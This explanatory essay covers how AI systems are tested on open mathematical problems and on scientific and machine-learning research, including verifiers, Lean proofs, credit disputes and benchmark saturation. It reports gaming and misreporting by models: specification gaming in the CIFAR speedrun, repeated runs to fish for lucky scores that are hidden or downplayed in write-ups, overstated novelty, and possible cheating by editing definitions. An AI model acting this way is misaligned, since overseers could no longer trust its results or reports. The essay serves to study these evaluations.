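FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI expanded to 50 problems in July 2026, has no answer key. Each problem requires a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and comes with a program, called a verifier, that tests any object a model proposes.

One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of size 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+ form one of size 4, which can be checked with six comparisons of rows. For size 668, the number of ways to fill the grid has more than 134,000 digits, so no computer could try them all. But checking a proposed grid takes only 222,778 comparisons of rows, which a laptop can do in seconds. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI,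 after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

A verifier can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. Some verifiers check only for strong numerical evidence, not a proof. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions, much like the broken tests in SWE-bench. The mathematicians who contribute the problems also write the verifiers. Epoch AI finds that thinking of suitable problems is harder than writing verifiers, since few interesting questions have answers that a program can check.

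Solutions also differ in importance. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to a breakthrough that most mathematicians would want to know about. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that GPT-5.4 Pro had produced the first AI solution in March 2026, to a problem in the lowest tier. Epoch AI later decided that the problem had not been notable enough and removed it. Removing a problem after an AI has solved it can look like raising the standard in response, so it would be better to settle a problem's importance before anyone solves it.

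It can also be hard to say who solved a problem. After people and AI together solved a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a mathematical structure, one author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first classed this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone, and relabelled several problems.

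### Checking every step of a proof

Most open problems call for a general proof, which no verifier of this kind can test. A proof checker can test one if it is written in a strict formal language, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps.

Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. All were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model can complete a task by either proving or disproving the conjecture. An agent could try to cheat by changing a definition to make the conjecture trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. The grading program therefore requires the original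 statement and definitions, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the proof outside the agent's environment.

Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two groups of members have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős guessed that the largest number in such a set of n members could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that it can. The disproof cost $405, so it isn't included in the 3% benchmark score, which measures what Astra could do for $300 per problem. The score may understate the model's mathematical ability, because a correct argument doesn't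 count if the model can't write it in Lean. If the argument relies on a standard theorem that is missing from Lean's library, the model has to prove that too.

The kernel certifies the proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Erdős problem 741, for example, concerns the density of a set of numbers. An earlier AI system produced valid proofs that the claim is false under one meaning of "density" and true under another, while the question remains open under a third. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which proof answers Erdős's question.

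### Expert readers

First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, has experts read the answers because a valid proof can still be unreadable or fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research and already have solutions, which the mathematicians keep private until the test is over. In October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade five systems' anonymised answers to ten problems. Wrong answers lost points, so they scored worse than blank ones.

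First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that uses GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. The experts found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers, a shortcoming that a proof checker would have missed.

Expert verdicts are partly subjective, and experts have to judge each new system from scratch. After the previous round in June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the best model's score at "six or seven" out of ten.

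### Matrix multiplication

Between September and December 2026, AI settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. One was how quickly a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The usual method takes n³ multiplications. If we cut each matrix into four blocks, the usual method needs eight block multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). When a program applies his method repeatedly to ever smaller blocks, each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven. The work grows as n to the power 2.81, because 2 to the power 2.81 is about 7.

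The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can approach. By 2024, researchers had brought the best known upper bound down to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's system proved in October that 9/4 is achievable and in November that nothing lower is. At that exponent, doubling n multiplies the number of operations by about 4.76.

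OpenAI's October proof was non-constructive, meaning it showed that fast enough methods exist without giving one. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) presented an explicit algorithm within the month, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a separate constructive proof. The November result concerns every possible method, including undiscovered ones, so testing algorithms could never establish it.

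The result on the exponent has a Lean proof. Maier read the formal statement and found that it covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the theorem in the paper also allows division. Lean's kernel could not have detected this difference, because it checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the paper. The difference is small, since Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

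The matrix result belongs to a larger collection of AI-generated mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results the company released on 6 October came from one prompt to one agent. On average, each used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. The 111-page November proof may have needed far more computing.

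### The invariant subspace problem

A rotation of three-dimensional space moves almost every line through the centre but leaves its axis in place. A line, plane or larger flat slice that an operation maps into itself is an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has one other than the zero point and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles much like those of ordinary space, and a bounded operator never stretches lengths by more than a fixed factor. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read published operators with no such subspace, but only on Banach spaces, which have lengths and need not have angles.

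On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a Hilbert space example that an internal Claude model had found. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) expanded every definition in the Lean proof's statement and confirmed that it did not describe a Banach space. If it had, even a valid proof would not have addressed the problem. The auditors also rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separately written kernels, all of which accepted it. The statement correctly requires subspaces to be closed, meaning they contain the limits of their own sequences. Without this condition the claim would be false, and the proof failed when the auditors removed it.

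The example contradicts two papers from 2023, one by Enflo, which claimed that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Both claims must be wrong unless there is a fault in Lean's logic or in its library's definitions. Without the Lean proof, readers would have had to weigh one long argument against another.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, set by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Of the problem's four official versions, A and B require a proof that this never happens, while C and D require an example in which it does, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

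On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex then spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

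OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes.

People steered the search, giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and also setting some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.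 The 88 hours is therefore the time taken by a very large system with expert direction, not by one model answering one prompt.

### Unpublished work as a possible leak

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a similar approach for about a year. They were building on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's ideas about using an outside force to make the equations break down, as Scientific American describes. In August, with a lot of help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

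Leaked answers can raise a model's score on an ordinary test, and unpublished work on an open problem can have the same effect. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that a famous problem was within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI acknowledges the rumour's role, but whether anything else reached its researchers or its model is disputed.

Buckmaster argues that almost nobody else was pursuing the approach that uses an outside force, and that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to settle on it within days. Buckmaster had also entered drafts into Codex throughout the project, but does not know whether OpenAI used them and does not accuse it of doing so.

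OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of this work before its public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result is for the case without a force. OpenAI says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

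The choice of route is weak evidence of a leak, because versions C and D are part of the official problem, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The differences between the proofs are evidence against copying, though a hint about which direction to try might not show in the final argument. The dispute affects how much of the discovery to credit to the model, not whether the proof is correct. A cleaner test would use a model whose training ended before anyone made progress on the problem, and would publish every prompt.

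People can also mistake a published solution for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions in existing papers that were missing from Bloom's catalogue.

### Counting the failures

Announcements of solved problems do not show how often a system fails. A system that solves 1% of the open problems it tries would give its developer 40 discoveries to announce after 4,000 attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that attempts on other major problems had failed, but the company did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

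OpenAI gave more information about its October release, in which its model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of these results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried, and that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. They add that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three others and repaired 14. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

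Counting failed attempts also raises the apparent price of a discovery. After the scored run of *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose from two conjectures to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five, because 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed.

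Astra's 3% isn't directly comparable with the 9% in OpenAI's release, which came from a stronger internal model and a different set of problems. The Erdős set will shrink as people and machines solve its conjectures, and later models may learn the published solutions in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on conjectures that were still open when the newest model's training data ended, which leaves fewer problems for each new comparison.

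## Scientific and machine-learning research

Someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a new training method produces better AI models, or whether a new protein attaches to its target, since a proof checker can't verify either. The results are noisy and open to different interpretations. Some tests of AI on this kind of research reduce the work to a single number, while in others experts read a whole paper.

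### Scores with no known maximum

Developers usually train a language model first to continue text, which produces a base model, and then to follow instructions as an assistant, which is called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can do post-training on their own. An agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one AI chip. It has to find or create training data, choose a method and submit a trained model. Four base models and seven benchmarks give 28 combinations.

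HumanEval and GPQA are among the seven benchmarks. They no longer separate the best models, but they are still useful here because small base models do badly on them. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit someone else's model. If a judge model detects either violation, the run gets the base model's score.

The human reference is the companies' official post-trained versions of the same four models. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by 1/(r − b), where r is the official versions' average score on it and b is the base models' average, so closing the whole gap on any benchmark adds about 6.2 points to the overall score. The base models score 7.5% overall and the official versions 51.1%.

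Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result in March 2026, at 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%. About a third of Opus 4.6's gain over the base models came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can call a software function correctly. Some of the remaining gain may come from teaching the models how to present their answers. When Rank and colleagues showed the untrained base models a few worked examples with each question, the models' score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%.

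Agents can exceed the official score of 51.1% because they only have to improve one benchmark at a time, while companies use thousands of chip-hours to make these models good at many things. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Nobody knows how close to 100% such a small model can get after ten hours of training.

Later entries are harder to compare because researchers now build harnesses specifically for this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several, including one that organises different ways of preparing data into a tree and another that leads the agent through planning, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares specialised harnesses with general coding agents that use newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores can also vary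 widely between general harnesses. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models.

Epoch AI also puts ALE-Bench and AlgoTune in this category. In ALE-Bench, the agent writes a program that searches for a good solution to a problem such as planning delivery routes, where the best possible solution may be unknown. Its results are compared with those of people who entered the same contests. AlgoTune measures how much an agent can speed up a numerical program. If the existing program takes ten seconds and the agent's version takes four, the speed-up is 2.5. If a later agent gets it down to two seconds, the speed-up is 5. The test can therefore continue to separate agents long after they have all beaten the existing program.

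AI systems have already beaten people on some tasks of this type. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes one, TTT-Discover, which improved a graphics-chip program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. The new version was more than 15% better than the best human one. The engineers who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Muon, a training method that people developed in 2024, cut the time for a standard small training job by a similar percentage, 21%, but it was a new method rather than a better version of a known one.

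Models can also score well on these tasks by exploiting loopholes. One task is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes Claude Fable 5 as the state of the art both at this task and at following the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI compared the gains from their methods over the existing one with SDPO's.

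Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI credited it with 15% after comparing results at similar training times and excluding gains from methods the task's rules didn't allow. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better if only the best run counts. For example, if scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Both also presented existing ideas as largely new, so a person would have had to check everything before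 using the results.

Epoch AI later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with ideas.

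This is one task based on one paper, and no human researchers attempted it under the same conditions. Epoch AI also chose SDPO after its inventors had shown that it worked, and many research projects produce nothing as useful. A score of 15% is low compared with a successful paper's result, but an average research team with the same budget might not do much better.

### Two papers judged by the original authors

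Some developers have tested AI research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. One paper, from a system called Zochi, was accepted at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. But acceptance is weak evidence of research ability, partly because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes, as with open problems in mathematics.

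Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors review the agent's work. They tested two questions, one about the personas that language models adopt and another about how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, along with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments.

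The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Their choices about what to investigate were much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and finished with more than half of their running budget unused. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly added caveats when they should have changed the experiments.

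The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. That could have lowered the scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain errors in the papers, such as a general conclusion drawn from a few failed tests. The small sample is a bigger limitation. Both papers were rejected, but with only two papers, the 95% Wilson interval for the true acceptance rate extends up to 66%. How the agents failed is more informative, particularly because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions in a different harness.

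Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents abandoned attractive claims too readily. One possible reason for the contrast with Epoch AI's experiment is that these agents had no benchmark score to raise by repeating a run.

### Choosing what to study

Some benchmarks test research judgement separately from engineering, because poor judgement can waste months of good engineering. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. In groups of four, the researchers scored proposals individually, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers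 would agree on which proposal is better in 77% of these pairs.

In TASTE, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred. Fable 5 did best, with 60%, while guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so even that score may be luck, especially since it was the highest of many. In a November rerun, described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The test is too small to rank the models, but the results give no sign that newer ones are catching up with the researchers.

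A comment on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which studies would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) evaluates agents' research ideas by comparing them with papers published after a cutoff date. An idea that nobody pursued may still be good, so blinded experts also judged the agents' unmatched proposals. They considered these less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. The agents' ideas therefore seem weaker as well as different.

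Models look better when the research problem is fixed and they can learn from experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing a model's experiments need to reach an expert's score. A model that needs half as much as the best expert has a multiplier of 2. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores relative to the expert, ignoring computing, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

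### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents did much better on a set of safety problems with a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten faults in small open-weight models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, get a score and share the result with the others.

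The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closes. They then take the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that fails to improve the result on even one benchmark scores zero, and a separate check rejects methods that damage the model's general abilities.

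The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for agreeing with users' mistakes to 96% for reward hacking. The methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on larger models. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, but it had used the same audit to choose its methods.

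For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero once it had to pass the check on general abilities. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison is tilted in the agents' favour because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per fault. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun a method to try to get a higher score by chance,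 as in Epoch AI's experiment.

Before these agents started, people had done much of the hard thinking by defining each fault, choosing and checking the benchmarks, and building a system that scored an idea within hours at most. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what evidence would answer the question. This difference probably explains most of the contrast between the two studies.

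A clear target isn't always enough, though. Epoch AI's task had one too, but it required a new method that could beat a strong existing one, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents could succeed by adapting known methods to models with plenty of room for improvement. For example, 98% of the agents' methods for stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes followed an approach from a 2023 paper. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

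### Protein designs in the laboratory

A half-hour training run gives an agent quick feedback, but many sciences depend on slower physical experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists the need for real-world data as one factor that could limit progress even if agents' judgement improves.

In November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory results for proteins that its general-purpose models had helped to design, a task for which biologists normally use specialised models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

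A binding assay tests whether one molecule attaches to another. In the simplest case, the share of target molecules with a protein attached is c/(c + K), where c is the protein's concentration and K is the concentration at which half of the targets are occupied. If c is 100, a protein with a K of 10 occupies 91% of the targets, while one with a K of 1,000 occupies 9%. Whether the weaker-binding protein counts as a success depends on the concentration and threshold the laboratory chooses, so success rates from different assays may not be comparable.

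A rate of 11% would still be useful, because if every design had that chance of binding, a set of 20 designs for one target would include at least one success about 90% of the time. But most uses require more than binding. A protein can attach to the wrong part of its target or also stick to many other molecules, and a simple binding test doesn't show that it would work as a medicine.

Specialised models also supplied some of the amino-acid sequences and helped to choose which candidates to test. The 11% therefore measures the whole process and is weak evidence of how much GPT-6.2's reasoning added. Testing designs from the specialised models alone in the same assay would help to separate the contributions.

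### Was the CRISPR-like system new?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team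 can't access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, a similar result is weak evidence of a leak. Two groups looking for unusual enzymes in the same kinds of databases could easily find the same system. If they did so independently, the second finding would make the first more credible, but it would also mean that someone already knew of the system when Claude found it. A search of published papers can't reveal that earlier work, since it was unpublished.

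Anthropic's reply addresses whether the Copenhagen work could have reached Claude or the biology team through user transcripts, but it doesn't settle how much people directed the search. To judge that, outsiders would need the agents' original instructions and a record of who chose which results to follow up. A future test could avoid part of the problem by borrowing from the shadow evaluations. Biologists would keep an unpublished discovery away from AI services, give the agents only the general question, and compare their answers with the discovery.

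## Studies that compare many benchmarks

In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text benchmarks for language models to find out how common saturation is and which kinds of test resist it. By their measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. Audits of single benchmarks, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, can't answer these questions.

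Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports used 190 different benchmarks. From these, they kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added widely cited tests and some that filled gaps, such as tests in several languages. The final 60 benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

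### How the saturation index works

For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best scores and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance alone might produce. If the first model scores s₁ and the fifth scores s₅ on a test with n items, the saturation index is

exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α)

The index is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated at an index of 0.7 or more, and very highly saturated at 0.9 or more.

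With α = 1, the denominator is the ordinary standard error of the difference between two scores. The default, α = 0.5, replaces the number of items with its square root, so a test with 500 items counts as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because some benchmarks have a few dozen items and others have hundreds of thousands. With α = 1, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated.

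Suppose a test has 500 items, the first model scores 80.9% and the fifth scores 76%. If every item counts fully, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the gap of 4.9 points gives R = 1.89 and an index of 0.03. At the default weighting, the standard error grows to 12.3 points, R falls to 0.40 and the index rises to 0.85. The same scores can therefore get a low or a high label depending on the weighting. The table adds two real benchmarks, using the scores OpenAI listed for six models when it released GPT-6 Astra.

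| Test | Items | First | Fifth | Default index | Index if every item counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 500 | 80.9% | 76.0% | 0.85 (high) | 0.03 (low) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.0% | 93.7% | 0.93 (very high) | 0.34 (moderate) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 0.49 (moderate) | 0.003 (very low) |

GPQA Diamond ranks as more saturated than Terminal-Bench 4.0 in both columns, but both labels change. Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern across their 60 benchmarks. Moving α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by √n, which lowers every index. This would preserve the order if all the tests had the same number of items. Their sizes differ, so some tests change places, but the rank correlation between the two settings is still 0.92. The labels depend on fixed cut-offs, so lowering the indices changed most of them, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs. When Akhtar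 and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, 29 benchmarks kept their labels, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

The index is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the count of 29 is much less reliable. Under the default weighting, benchmarks also qualify as "high" fairly easily. In the 500-item example, the test would still count as highly saturated if the fifth model scored as low as 73.5%, even though a gap of 7.4 points is 2.8 ordinary standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

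Another problem is that the index doesn't measure how close the scores are to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues include this condition in their definition of saturation, but their formula uses the best score so far as the limit, so five models that all score about 20% on a test would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of the 29 may therefore be cases of stagnation, where a better model could still score higher.

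### Age, size and expert authors

Older benchmarks were only slightly more saturated than newer ones. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Since about four in ten benchmarks were highly saturated within two years of release, test builders can't expect a new one to stay useful for long.

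Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula depends on the number of items. With scores of 80.9% and 76%, the index is 0.95 for a test with 50 items and 0.60 for one with 5,000. Extra items do help to separate models with similar scores, but a lower index doesn't mean that models take longer to master a large test.

Several other features made no clear difference to saturation. Tests that ask for written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Tests in several languages seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the rest, but were nearly two years older.

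Tests written or selected by experts were somewhat less saturated than crowdsourced tests of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a series of grid puzzles, as an example of a test that remained unsaturated despite years of exposure. Its first edition, from 2019, is now saturated. In OpenAI's September 2026 results, all five models with a score on that edition got either 97.5% or 98.5%. Good design may have delayed saturation by several years.

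### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues claim in their conference abstract that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". This is a strong conclusion to draw from four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate among private tests would run from 15% to 85%. Private tests could saturate much more slowly or much faster than public ones, and a sample this small would probably not reveal the difference.

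Hiding a test's questions also makes high scores more trustworthy. Models can saturate a public test because they have seen the answers, without having learned the skill it measures. A private test that models saturated by learning the skill would get the same index. So even a much larger study that found no difference in saturation wouldn't show that secrecy is useless.

Replacing the questions may work better than hiding them. OpenAI replaced the questions in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test, but OpenAI was concerned that models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws no more than three months old. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop,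 because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. The new version does separate the models again. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend this kind of regular refresh, along with larger tests, published margins of error and a rule for when to retire a test.

### Tests outside the study

The study excludes tests with pictures and contains no tests with robots. Its formula is meant for scores averaged over a fixed set of items, so it doesn't suit ratings based on human judges' comparisons. The study therefore can't show whether the newer kinds of test last longer than text exams.

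Benchmarks of physical tasks can soon become too easy. Models had already reached near-perfect scores on LIBERO's simulated table-top tasks, and another robot test, AA-Robotics v0.1, is also becoming too easy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had previewed the test only a month earlier and was already adding harder tasks because models from OpenAI and Anthropic could do most of the basic ones.

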